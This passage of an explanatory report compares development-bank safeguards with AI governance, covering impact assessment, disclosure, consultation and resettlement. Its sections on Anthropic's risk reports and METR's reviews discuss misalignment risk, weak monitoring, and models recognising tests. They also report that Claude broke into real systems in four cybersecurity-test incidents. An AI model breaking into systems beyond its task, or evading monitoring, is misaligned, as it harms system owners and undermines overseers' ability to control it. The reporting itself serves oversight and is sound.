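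This covers much less than a bank assessment does. The deployer does not have to compare alternatives such as hiring more staff, draw up a budget for protective measures, or establish a baseline. A benefits office could list wrongful refusals as a risk without finding out how often its officers wrongly refuse claims today, so nobody could tell later whether the software had increased them. The duty does not apply yet, so there are no compulsory assessments to evaluate.

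ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international standard, is broader. It advises an organization to document a system's purpose, data, model and place of use, then how its foreseeable benefits, harms, failures and misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It also covers when to assess and who should approve the result. But the standard has no pass mark and lets each organization decide how sensitive a use must be to need closer study.

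Developers of general-purpose models publish system cards, which report tests of a model at its release. Some also publish risk reports, which use such tests and other evidence to argue that the company's models are safe enough. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In it, the company's staff judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an internal and an outside review alongside the report.

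*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of completed documents, found the same imbalance that the Inspection Panel had found. It examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later evaluations. The developers' coverage of social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental costs had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better, but they could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from or what labor went into moderating content. The study did not check whether developers' predictions came true, and nobody seems to have done that for AI assessments as Culhane did for impact statements.

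### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went much further than Article 27 will require. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag new welfare applications that officials should investigate for errors or fraud. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, who had access to the city's data and staff, describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

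The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more of the real errors and treat applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did. It chose a type of model that people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The team trained it on past investigations, tested it for bias and paid the consultancy Deloitte to review it. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and opposed the project.

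In the first tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though it did not use nationality. After the team reweighted the training data, the difference largely disappeared. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications, alongside the caseworkers' usual screening. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding real errors. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

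The assessment on past data had in effect predicted that the system would be fair and more accurate, and both predictions failed. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since the flagged applicants in each group were only a fraction of the 1,600. But the city could stop without settling that question, because the model had shown no benefit to weigh against the doubts. An agency can often test an assessment of software by running a three-month pilot, which a bank cannot do with a dam. Amsterdam's experience is a good argument for requiring such a test before an agency relies on an assessment. After the pilot ended, caseworkers again chose whom to investigate, with whatever biases they have.

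### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Few AI developers' assessments of their own models get a detailed outside check. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered its models as of 15 July, got one from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In February the rating was very low, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

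Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. It published a review by Claude, its own model, which is not an independent reviewer.

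METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

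Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The low rating may not last, because an argument based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable.

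The other reviews of 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

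An outside check can also turn up facts that the company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. Later, while gathering records for METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

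These checks depended on Anthropic's permission. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and Anthropic can take back any power METR has. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and no longer claimed a veto over their published risk analysis (Akinai, 2026, in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun). This lets the reviewers see more but gives them no more power to act on what they find.

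Another option is for the outsider to write the assessment. METR did so in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No large development bank works this way. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that an assessment written by an outsider should produce franker findings than a self-written one, provided the companies do not choose the assessor.

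Even a frank assessor would struggle to make predictions that anyone can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Culhane had the same trouble with impact statements. Estimates of catastrophic risk are also hard to check against outcomes. A year without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the annual risk were 5%, and 99.9% likely if it were 0.1%, so one such year is very weak evidence about which figure is right. Reviewers therefore have to examine the argument and the evidence for it instead of waiting for the outcome.

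### Who decides what counts as an impact

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), raise the same objection as *Assembling Accountability*, that an impact is only what assessors have agreed to measure. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore leave a harm out of the assessment without falsifying anything. At Sardar Sarovar, land lost to the canals did not count toward resettlement benefits, although flooded land did.

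This can happen with software. Suppose a fraud model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group 200 have made a serious error, and in the second 100. In both groups the model catches 60% of the errors, and half of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 blameless people in the first group, or 15%, and 60 of the 900 in the second, or about 7%. Blameless people in the first group are therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation, but an assessor who reports only the accuracy of the flags will find that the model treats the groups equally.

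Andrew Selbst makes an institutional version of the objection in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that a law that requires companies to assess themselves has to leave them discretion, because they know the technology best. Companies will tend to use that discretion to fit the requirement into their ordinary business, until completing the paperwork counts as compliance.

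One response is to take the choice of impacts away from the assessor. The World Bank's ten standards set a list of subjects that a client cannot drop just because they are inconvenient, and Article 27 refers to fundamental rights that the deployer did not write. This works well to keep assessors from leaving out a subject, but less well to keep them from choosing a convenient measure of it, because someone still has to turn a right to equal treatment into a figure, as in the fraud example.

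Metcalf and colleagues want affected people to help define the impacts. Amsterdam did ask for their views, but the team's tests did not address the Participation Council's objection. The council opposed screening applicants as potential fraudsters at all, whereas the tests compared error rates between groups. A model with perfectly equal error rates would have passed those tests while still doing the screening the council opposed.

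Selbst argues more modestly that an assessment makes companies think about harm early and leaves a record of what they tested, what they knew and which options they rejected. Regulators and researchers can learn from that record even if the company wrote it to serve its own interests, much as METR drew a less comforting conclusion from Anthropic's own evidence. But they can do so only if the company must keep the record and show it to someone free to disagree.

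## Disclosure and consultation before approval

An impact assessment helps families living along a planned road only if they see it while the government can still change the route. Before their boards vote on a project, development banks therefore require the client to publish information about it (disclosure) and ask affected people for their views (consultation).

### What a client must publish and ask

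The World Bank's *ESS10* (2018) sets out the tenth standard of the Environmental and Social Framework, with guidance for borrowers. A borrowing government must tell affected families how large the project is, how long the work will take, what harm it may cause and how the government plans to limit that harm. It must also tell them when and where it will hold meetings and how they can complain. The information must be in the relevant local languages and in a form people can use. Where many people cannot read, the guidance suggests sketches, physical models or films.

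The government must publish this information "as early as possible" before the Bank appraises the project, and early enough for people to influence the design. The standard doesn't specify a number of days. That suits projects of different sizes, but it also lets a government argue that three weeks was enough time to review a thousand-page assessment.

Consultation counts as meaningful if it begins early in planning, follows the release of information, continues as risks change, includes disadvantaged groups and is free of intimidation. The client must publish a record of whom it consulted, what they told it, and how it used their comments or why it did not. The client does not have to do what they ask, and after consulting them properly it can still go ahead with a project that displaces them.

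Free, prior and informed consent gives a community more power than consultation does. The seventh standard requires a client to obtain consent from the Indigenous or traditional communities it covers if a project would harm land or resources they traditionally own or use, relocate them from that land, or significantly harm cultural heritage central to their identity. Consent is collective, so a community can give it even if some members object. If the Bank cannot establish that the community has consented, it cannot go ahead with the parts of the project that affect that community. The Bank's previous policy required only free, prior and informed *consultation* leading to broad community support.

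Development banks have largely copied these rules from one another, as Bradlow and Chapman (2011) describe in *Public Participation and the Private Sector*. The Asian Development Bank's draft *Environmental and Social Standard 10* (2023) even has the same number as the World Bank's standard. Bradlow and Chapman trace the idea of prior informed consent to environmental treaties, such as the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and to the UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples.

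### The Pelosi Amendment

The best-known fixed disclosure period is the 120 days in the Pelosi Amendment, the 1989 US law on how the American director votes. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Assessment of environmental impact of proposed multilateral development bank actions*, works as follows:

1. The borrower or the bank completes an assessment, including alternatives and cumulative effects, and gives it to the bank's board.
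2. Affected groups and local organizations receive the assessment or a comprehensive summary, without proprietary information, and the bank announces it on its website.
3. The US Treasury consults three other agencies and determines whether both steps were complete at least 120 days before the vote.
4. If they were not, the Treasury instructs the US director not to vote in favor. The director may abstain or vote no.

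Although the law binds only the United States, and no single country can veto a World Bank project, the banks changed their procedures. Sanford and Fletcher (1998), in *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies*, a study for Congress, found that the Treasury ordered opposition to loans on these grounds 80 times in 1992, including 53 times solely because the assessment was late, and 21 times in 1993. From 1994 to 1996, the United States opposed loans only ten times, twice solely because of lateness. In 1996 the Asian Development Bank postponed a project because its assessment had circulated for only 119 days.

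Sanford and Fletcher report that most observers credited the amendment with much of this change. It cannot have been the only cause, because the World Bank had adopted its first assessment requirement shortly before the amendment became law. But the sharp fall in late assessments after the United States began withholding its votes is good evidence that the rule made assessments more timely. The banks also had reason to worry about funding, because Congress had already made future funding conditional on environmental improvements.

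Disclosure before approval was uneven. The IFC asked for disclosure only 60 days before approval, and about half of the assessments for its riskiest projects met the American deadline. Until Congress settled the matter in 1997, the Treasury argued that the amendment did not apply to the IFC. The banks also did not require intermediaries to tell the public about the smaller projects that the intermediaries financed.

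The rule had much less effect on whether projects went ahead. GAO's *International Environmental Oversight* (2008), an audit for Congress, found that the United States declined to support 34 World Bank Group projects between January 2004 and May 2008 because they did not meet the amendment's requirements. The board approved all 34. Of about 180 projects in Category A, the highest-risk category, 23 were among the 34, so most of the riskiest projects apparently did comply.

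The auditors also found that, despite the 120 days of publication, the Treasury usually reviewed a project only one to three weeks before the vote, when the design was often final. Agencies discussed an average of 60 proposals in a weekly meeting of about an hour. Construction of a gold mine in Guatemala started a month before the IFC's board voted on it. The Treasury objected that the audit overlooked its informal efforts to influence designs, but could not give GAO evidence of their effect.

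A powerful shareholder can also weaken a bank's commitments. In 2026 the World Bank abandoned its target of devoting 45% of its funding to climate finance (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Q&A*). It did so after pressure from the Trump administration, according to *World Bank scraps climate financing after facing pressure from Trump* (Patteson, 2026).

### Where consultation went wrong

Consultation or disclosure was at issue in 30 of the World Bank Inspection Panel's first 34 investigations and 106 of its first 120 complaints, according to the Panel's *Consultation, participation, and disclosure of information* (2017). The Panel cautions that its cases involve unusually troubled projects.

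Documents often came too late or in the wrong language. *The World Bank Inspection Panel* (Castro de la Mata, El-Bakri and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Yoruba translation of the resettlement plan for a West African gas pipeline appeared two years after people had received their last compensation. In Kenya, a geothermal project moved four Maasai villages without providing its documents in Maa, the villagers' language. People in both places had to decide about land and income without the information they needed.

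In other cases the client held meetings only after it had made the main decisions. The Panel found that this happened with a power plant in Albania, where people also received inadequate notice and documents were not properly released beforehand. It concluded that real engagement could have revealed people's fears and prevented harm. That is plausible, though nobody can know whether the client would have listened.

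Clients also consulted the wrong people. At Mundra in India, where the IFC helped finance a coal power plant, the CAO found in 2013 that the IFC had not made sure its client properly considered and consulted fishing families who lived on the shore for part of the year. In Honduras, a land-titling project set up a committee to represent the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. The main Garífuna federations rejected the committee, and the Panel doubted in 2007 that it could legitimately speak for the Garífuna. The tenth standard now requires clients to make reasonable efforts to check that village heads, religious leaders and other representatives really convey their communities' views.

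Even when the right people are consulted, they may not speak freely. In its Qinghai investigation, the World Bank Inspection Panel concluded that full consultation is impossible if people believe the authorities could punish them for opposing a project. A later Panel report includes alleged reprisals against people who had merely raised concerns about a project or opposed it. A meeting at which nobody objects is therefore weak evidence of support, especially if officials or police are in the room.

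A board cannot easily detect any of this from a list of meetings and attendance figures. The U.S. Code therefore also instructs US directors to press the banks to give their boards a complete and accurate record of consultation before the boards vote.

### When consultation changed the design

Consultation on the oil pipeline from Chad to Cameroon was partly bad and partly useful. The Panel found that security forces had been present at the early meetings in Chad, which was incompatible with the Bank's policy. But after the oil companies published a draft assessment in 1997, environmental groups criticized it in detail, and the companies moved the route to avoid the Mbéré rift valley and reduce damage to the Deng Deng forest. The critics had a specific document to answer, the companies had not started building, and the Bank had not yet approved its loans. Moving the route also cost far less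 than the critics' larger demand, to postpone the project until Chad could manage its oil money honestly.

Broader evidence comes from projects meant to benefit the people consulted. In *Does Participation Improve Performance?* (1995), Jonathan Isham, Deepa Narayan and Lant Pritchett compared 121 rural water projects and found that those with more participation by users performed better. But users and project staff both wanted working wells. A family that stands to lose its house has a direct conflict with the client, so consultation probably helps it less than the finding suggests.

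The timing of consultation seems to matter more than the number of meetings. Sanford and Fletcher found that banks often had assessments prepared separately from project design, and that the results arrived too late for designers to use. The useful period for consultation therefore runs from publication until the client stops considering other designs, which may be months before the board votes.

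### AI registers and what they leave out

The EU AI Act creates a public database in which developers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems before selling them. Under the 2024 text, developers must also register systems in the listed fields that they have declared exempt, so outsiders can look for doubtful exemptions. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system and include a summary of their fundamental-rights assessment. These duties will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

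Private deployers, such as banks and insurers, do not have to register their use. Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a section that only authorities can see, and public bodies do not have to enter a summary of the assessment there. Registration must come before use, but the Act sets no waiting period, so an agency could register a benefits system one day and use it the next. Canada sets no waiting period either. Developers of general-purpose models usually publish their system cards on the day of release.

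Existing registers have often been incomplete or late. British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. In the United States, GAO reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Canada published a register of more than 400 federal AI systems in November 2025, long after its directive took effect and a year after academics compiled their own list.

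The banks' early disclosure had similar gaps. According to Sanford and Fletcher, the banks' information centers often lacked documents that the banks' own policies promised. Under the Pelosi Amendment, a bank that published late lost an American vote. The AI registers need a comparable consequence, such as a rule that an agency may not pay for an unregistered system. The evidence from the banks suggests fairly strongly that such a rule would make the registers more complete, but much more weakly that it would make the systems better.

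### Consulting people whom a system affects

AI rules require little consultation. The preamble to the EU AI Act suggests that deployers could involve affected groups in their assessments where appropriate, but Article 27 does not oblige them to. Canada's questionnaire awards points for consultation. M-25-21 directs US agencies to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, which leaves the agencies considerable discretion over whether to do so.

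When AI teams consult people, those people seldom decide much. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles and interviewed 12 practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that participants usually gave opinions on particular features and rarely had a say in whether to build the system or what it was for. Amsterdam's Participation Council had the same difficulty with Smart Check.

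A Pittsburgh food charity gave participants more influence. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations help build models of how each would distribute donated food. The software then combined the models' rankings using a voting method. In a test on past donations, the software allocated more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without longer drives. The participants broadly shared the charity's aim, as the users of the rural wells did. People whom an agency might investigate for fraud may reject the aim itself, so the main question for them is whether they can argue against the system before the agency buys it.

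Agencies know whom to ask, so they can invite a sample of current claimants. They can also let claimants answer anonymously or through an advice charity, because claimants, like the families in Qinghai, may fear the agency consulting them. Model developers, by contrast, can mostly consult only stand-ins for the people affected, such as consumer groups or outside experts.

### Trade secrets and security

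Some information should stay confidential. Publishing the exact threshold that triggers a fraud check would help people commit fraud, and publishing a model's successful attack on a real computer network could help others repeat it. Developers also have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods from competitors.

Banks face the same problem with private clients. They have tried several solutions:

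| Arrangement | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| African Development Bank in the late 1990s | Environmental information only if the borrower agreed |
| Pelosi Amendment | At least a comprehensive summary without proprietary information; the board gets the assessment |
| IFC's 2012 disclosure policy | The IFC's own summary of a project's environmental and social risks, but not the client's commercially sensitive information |
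| World Bank's 2010 disclosure policy | Everything outside a list of exceptions, which include information that clients provide in confidence; people can appeal some refusals to outside experts |

The Pelosi arrangement is the most useful for AI because decision-makers can still see material that is kept confidential from the public. California's 2025 law on frontier models similarly lets large developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

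A redaction can still hide the most important finding. In 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions released an analysis of software that flags possible benefit fraud. The analysis found statistically significant disparities between groups, but officials had blacked out which groups the software was more likely to flag wrongly. Unlike withholding the fraud threshold, which protects the system, withholding the error rates mainly prevents claimants from finding out whether the software treats them unfairly. Officials can argue that fraudsters might learn something from the error rates too. An independent reviewer with the full document could decide whether each redaction is justified.

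### Who could impose a similar rule on AI

The Pelosi Amendment had three advantages: the United States belonged to many banks and voted on each loan, the banks wanted its money, and anyone could check compliance by counting the days between the assessment's release and the vote. The amendment also left officials little discretion. GAO describes a project in Iraq that the US government wanted to support but could not, because the assessment had missed the deadline.

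A large public buyer of AI systems comes closest to a development bank's position. A legislature could forbid agencies to sign or renew a contract for a high-impact system unless its assessment had been public for, say, 60 days. Buying software usually takes months, so publishing the assessment early would limit the delay. A developer that produced usable documentation for one large buyer could give it to others. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local agencies started by the city of San José in 2023, already has a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete. But an agency that wants a system is in the position of the bank's client as well as the bank, so another body, such as a finance ministry, would have to enforce the deadline.

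Shareholders in an AI company have less leverage because they elect directors and vote on occasional resolutions but do not vote on each release. Lenders can require disclosure in a loan contract, as development banks do when they finance a government's digital services. The Pelosi Amendment would probably not apply to a loan for benefits software, because it covers only proposals with a significant impact on the environment. Congress could extend it to projects that automate decisions about people's rights.

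MIGA, the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer, also offers a precedent for insurers. Its guidelines call for the release of assessments 60 days before its board votes on the riskiest projects. Private insurers could also ask for an assessment before they cover an AI deployment, but they would gain little by publishing it, and they care mainly about harm that leads to claims. Some may prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has allowed American insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and a company that accepts the exclusion has no disclosure condition to meet.

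## Resettlement: planning for the people who will lose

Consultation may move a road away from some houses, but the road will usually still take somebody's land. The client must then write a resettlement plan that lists the people who will lose, states what each will receive and sets aside the money for it. None of the main AI instruments requires anything similar.

### From the census to the completion audit

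The World Bank's *Land Acquisition, Restrictions on Land Use and Involuntary Resettlement* sets out the fifth standard of the Environmental and Social Framework (ESF), with guidance for borrowers. The standard covers both physical displacement, which is the loss of a home or residential land, and economic displacement, which is the loss of land or other assets that people need to earn a living. For example, a farmer who keeps her house but loses her field is economically displaced.

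For the road on the edge of the capital, the client starts with a census of everyone who lives, farms or trades on the land, and a survey of their incomes. It also announces a cut-off date, after which newcomers cannot claim compensation. Otherwise people could put up shacks along the route to collect payments. The Asian Development Bank's new standard requires the client to publicize the date, which is valid only for a limited time (Development Asia, 2026). A family the census missed can still qualify if it can show it was there before the date, according to the *Guidance Note for Management of Land Acquisition Involuntary Settlement* (2026) from the TDB, a development bank for eastern and southern Africa.

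The time limit matters because projects stall. At Bujagali in Uganda, an earlier dam project stopped after beginning a resettlement that affected about 8,700 people. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Involuntary Resettlement* (2016), a report on lessons from its cases, criticizes the plan for the dam that followed because it did not identify what these people had lost through the delay or provide for compensating them.

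Surveyors next list each household's losses, including land, buildings, trees, crops and access to things such as a well. They measure the losses exactly and look for conflicting claims to the same plot. What a household receives then depends on its legal position:

| Legal position | For the land | For buildings and crops | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds formal title | Replacement land or payment | Payment | Moving costs and help to restore income |
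| Has a claim that national law recognizes or could recognize, such as a customary right | Replacement land or payment | Payment | The same |
| Has no such claim, like many people in informal settlements | Nothing | Payment | The same, plus arrangements for adequate housing if the household must move |

Governments often resist paying people who have no legal title to their land. In *How the World Bank Broke Its Promise to Protect the Poor*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists describes how Lagos state, Nigeria, demolished the Badia East slum in 2013, in an area that a World Bank project was meant to improve. The state insisted the residents were illegal squatters, although some had lived there for decades. For larger buildings, it later offered 31% less than the Bank's consultants said they were worth. The Bank said it was not a party to the demolition and that its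 advice had led to compensation for most of those who complained.

Under the ESF, the client cannot take the land until it has made compensation available. If people live off the land, the client should offer them replacement land unless none is available. It must also aim to improve their livelihoods and living standards, or at least restore them in real terms. The plan might therefore budget for training, credit and an allowance until the first harvest. When displacement is significant, an outside auditor checks at the end whether people have recovered and proposes corrections if they have not.

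### Why market value is too little

The IFC's *Guidance Note 5: Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2012) defines replacement cost as the market value of an asset plus transaction costs. The client may not deduct depreciation, so it pays for a new house even if the old one was falling apart. For farmland, replacement cost also includes the cost of making a new field as good as the old one.

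Suppose a family owns one hectare of farmland and an old house. Similar land sells for $10,000 a hectare, taxes and fees add 10%, and clearing and fencing a new field costs $500 a hectare. The house would sell for $3,000, but a new one of the same size would cost $6,000 to build.

| Item | Market value | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| One hectare of land | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Taxes and fees | $0 | $1,000 |
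| Clearing and fencing | $0 | $500 |
| House | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$13,000** | **$17,500** |

If the client pays $13,000, the family can build a house for $6,000 and has $7,000 left. A hectare ready for planting costs $11,500, so the family can afford only 0.61 hectares. If the old one-hectare field earned $1,200 a year, the new one will earn about $730. The family needs $17,500 to replace both the house and the field.

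Even replacement cost is too little if the valuation is out of date. Several hundred families with compensation to spend may all look for land nearby. If that raises the price by 20% before this family buys, a usable hectare will cost $13,700, and the $11,500 left after building the house will buy only 0.84 hectares.

Valuers for the West African gas pipeline made several of these mistakes. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel, they used land values well below market prices and ignored inflation, transaction costs and the future income from perennial crops. Because of a further calculation error, people received one-tenth of what they were owed under the project's own method. In a power line project in Nepal, some families could not move because their first payments were too small and there was little land to buy.

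### Cernea's eight risks

Michael Cernea, the World Bank's first in-house sociologist, was behind its 1980 resettlement policy. He persuaded the Bank to adopt it after the Sobradinho dam in Brazil had forced more than 60,000 people from their homes, some of whom fled as the water came in. Cernea (1996), in *Eight Main Risks*, describes eight ways in which displacement makes people poor:

| Risk | How the road could cause it |
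|---|---|
| Landlessness | A family cannot buy a field as good as its old one |
| Joblessness | A farm laborer's employer loses the farm |
| Homelessness | A temporary shelter becomes permanent |
| Marginalization | A shopkeeper becomes a street vendor |
| Illness and death | The new site has unsafe water |
| Food insecurity | A family has no harvest in its first year |
| Loss of common property | People can no longer gather firewood or graze animals for free |
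| Social disarticulation | Neighbors who lent each other money and minded each other's children move to different places |

Planners can use the list before a project starts to see which losses their budget leaves out. The farm laborer, for example, owns no land, so a plan that pays only for assets would give him nothing. The risks also make one another worse. A family without a harvest may spend its compensation on food and then be unable to buy land.

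In *For a New Economics of Resettlement*, Cernea argues that cash compensation cannot repair the material and other losses that displaced people suffer. Resettlement policy aims to restore people's incomes, but a client that pays only for lost assets returns, at best, what it took, and does nothing about the months without income, the lost firewood or the neighbors who have moved away. Cernea therefore wants projects to invest in displaced people's recovery as well as compensate them.

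The village of Gameleira in Brazil was built for 35 families displaced by a Bank-financed dam. The families received new houses but had no fresh water, and ICIJ reported that some spent up to a third of their income buying it. They could no longer grow cash crops without rain. The Bank disagreed, saying the water supply was adequate in quantity and quality.

Cernea argues against compensating people with cash alone, but some people want cash. The Bank's own reviewers criticized projects that gave new houses to people who had asked for money. A family whose income comes from a job in the city may need little more than a fair price. Cernea's model also doesn't estimate how likely each risk is, and it lists material losses better than it explains why some members of a community recover faster than others.

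The World Bank Inspection Panel's cases mostly support Cernea. The Panel examined 21 investigations and one pilot case involving resettlement, and found problems with restoring livelihoods in 18 of the 22 and with compensation in 15. It concluded that cash payments for lost assets are often not enough, as with Maasai families in Kenya who lost their income from tourists when they moved to make way for a geothermal plant. These projects, like others the Panel has handled, were unusually troubled.

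### The 1994 review

The World Bank has reviewed its own resettlement record several times. For *Resettlement and development*, published in 1994, a task force under Cernea examined all 192 projects with resettlement in the Bank's portfolio between 1986 and 1993. These projects displaced about 2.5 million people. Koenig's *Toward Local Development and Mitigating Impoverishment in Development-Induced Displacement and Resettlement* attributes 63% of the displacement to dams.

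The task force compared practice with policy and tried to correct problems in projects still under way. It found that projects would move 47% more people than staff had estimated before approval. Income data were poor, but projects often seemed not to have restored people's living standards. Cernea was judging how staff had applied a policy he had designed, so the review was more likely to fault the staff than the policy.

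Some of the undercounts were very large. The Bank expected to move fewer than 200 people for Ruzizi II, on the border between Rwanda and what was then Zaire, but the project displaced about 15,000, according to *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten* by International Rivers, a group that campaigns against large dams. But accurate forecasts are possible. For a hydropower project in the Chinese province of Fujian, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) reported 41,054 affected people at appraisal and 39,393 at completion.

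### The reviews released in 2015

The Bank reviewed its resettlement work again in two phases. Phase I, finished in May 2012, was a desk study of projects from 1990 to 2010. International Rivers reports that in 2009 the Bank had figures for how many people were affected in only 204 of its 747 active projects with resettlement. Those 204 projects affected about 3 million people.

For Phase II, the World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review Phase II* (2014), Bank specialists examined 59 projects that had been running for at least three years. They read the files and contacted project staff when they needed more information. They rated how well each project had dealt with the main kinds of loss:

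| Outcome | Projects where it applied | Satisfactory or marginally so | Unsatisfactory or marginally so | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for lost assets | 57 | 41 | 9 | 7 |
| Relocation | 44 | 15 | 2 | 27 |
| Restored income | 43 | 17 | 2 | 24 |

The reviewers could not tell what had happened to relocated people in 27 of 44 projects, or 61%. Most of the projects they could rate had done well, but the true success rate for relocation could be anywhere from 34%, if all the unknown cases failed, to 95%, if they all succeeded. Well-run projects may also have been more likely to have files with enough information to rate. Only ten of the 59 projects had the client's own monitoring reports on file, and four of those had just one.

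The sample also left out projects that had no resettlement plan. The Bank could approve a project with only a policy framework, in which the client promises to follow the rules once it knows who will have to move. Of 172 projects with such a framework, only 31 also had a resettlement plan in the Bank's electronic records. Some of the others may not have displaced anyone, but the Bank often could not document that.

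Two findings complicate the case for planning. Outcomes were similar whether the client wrote the plan before the Bank's appraisal or during the project. The best predictor of success seemed to be the client's capacity to manage resettlement. A plan also does little without money, and many projects had not budgeted for land, which was the main reason compensation came late.

The Bank released the reviews on 4 March 2015 along with its response. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, admitted that it had supervised resettlement poorly, had not carried out plans well enough and had no strong system for tracking compliance (World Bank, 2015). The World Bank's *Action Plan* (2015) proposed a 15% increase in the central budget for safeguards, a database to track resettlement and more independence for social and environmental specialists. The Bank had held Phase I for almost three years. ICIJ's *Former World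 Bank officials raise doubts about reform plan* (2015) reported that the Bank published the reviews five days after ICIJ and The Huffington Post had told it about their findings, and that a Bank spokesman denied any connection.

Eighty-five organizations and experts from 37 countries told Kim that the plan was inadequate (Human Rights Watch, 2015). Their main objection, set out in Inclusive Development International's *Action Plan Inadequate Response to Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2015), was that the Bank did not intend to find the people it had already lost track of. They wanted the Bank to identify these people and help them through new grant-funded projects. The action plan would improve the records of later projects, but it includes no such search and would do nothing for families who had already lost their land.

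### ICIJ's count and the objections to it

In April 2015 ICIJ published its own count, *Evicted and Abandoned*. Reporters searched the Bank's documents for projects approved between 2004 and 2013 and added up the affected people listed in the projects' resettlement plans. They estimated that the projects had displaced 3,350,449 people physically or economically. The list had 969 projects, but ICIJ's *124 Countries, 969 Projects, 3.4m Displaced* shows that displacement was confirmed in only 422 of them and possible in the rest.

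The total includes people who lost less than 1% of their land, so it is not the number of people evicted. Most of the figures were forecasts from plans rather than counts of what later happened. ICIJ did not claim that everyone on its list had gone without fair compensation. On the other hand, it left out IFC projects, as well as documents available only in Chinese, Arabic or Indonesian, and many projects had no usable figure. Vietnam, China and India account for 81% of the total, which may partly reflect better record-keeping there.

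The Bank's regional director for the South Caucasus called the report "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Armenian outlet Hetq. One of the listed projects, an irrigation scheme, had not moved anybody from their home, although some owners had agreed to pipes under their land. ICIJ later removed three projects where documents showed no displacement, but this did not change its estimate of the number of people. The Inspection Panel also said, in *Inspection Panel Comments on Recent Press Coverage Regarding World Bank's Resettlement Practices* (2015), that the articles were inaccurate about its recent cases. These objections are good reasons not to call the 3.4 million people evictees, but the Bank did not have a better total.

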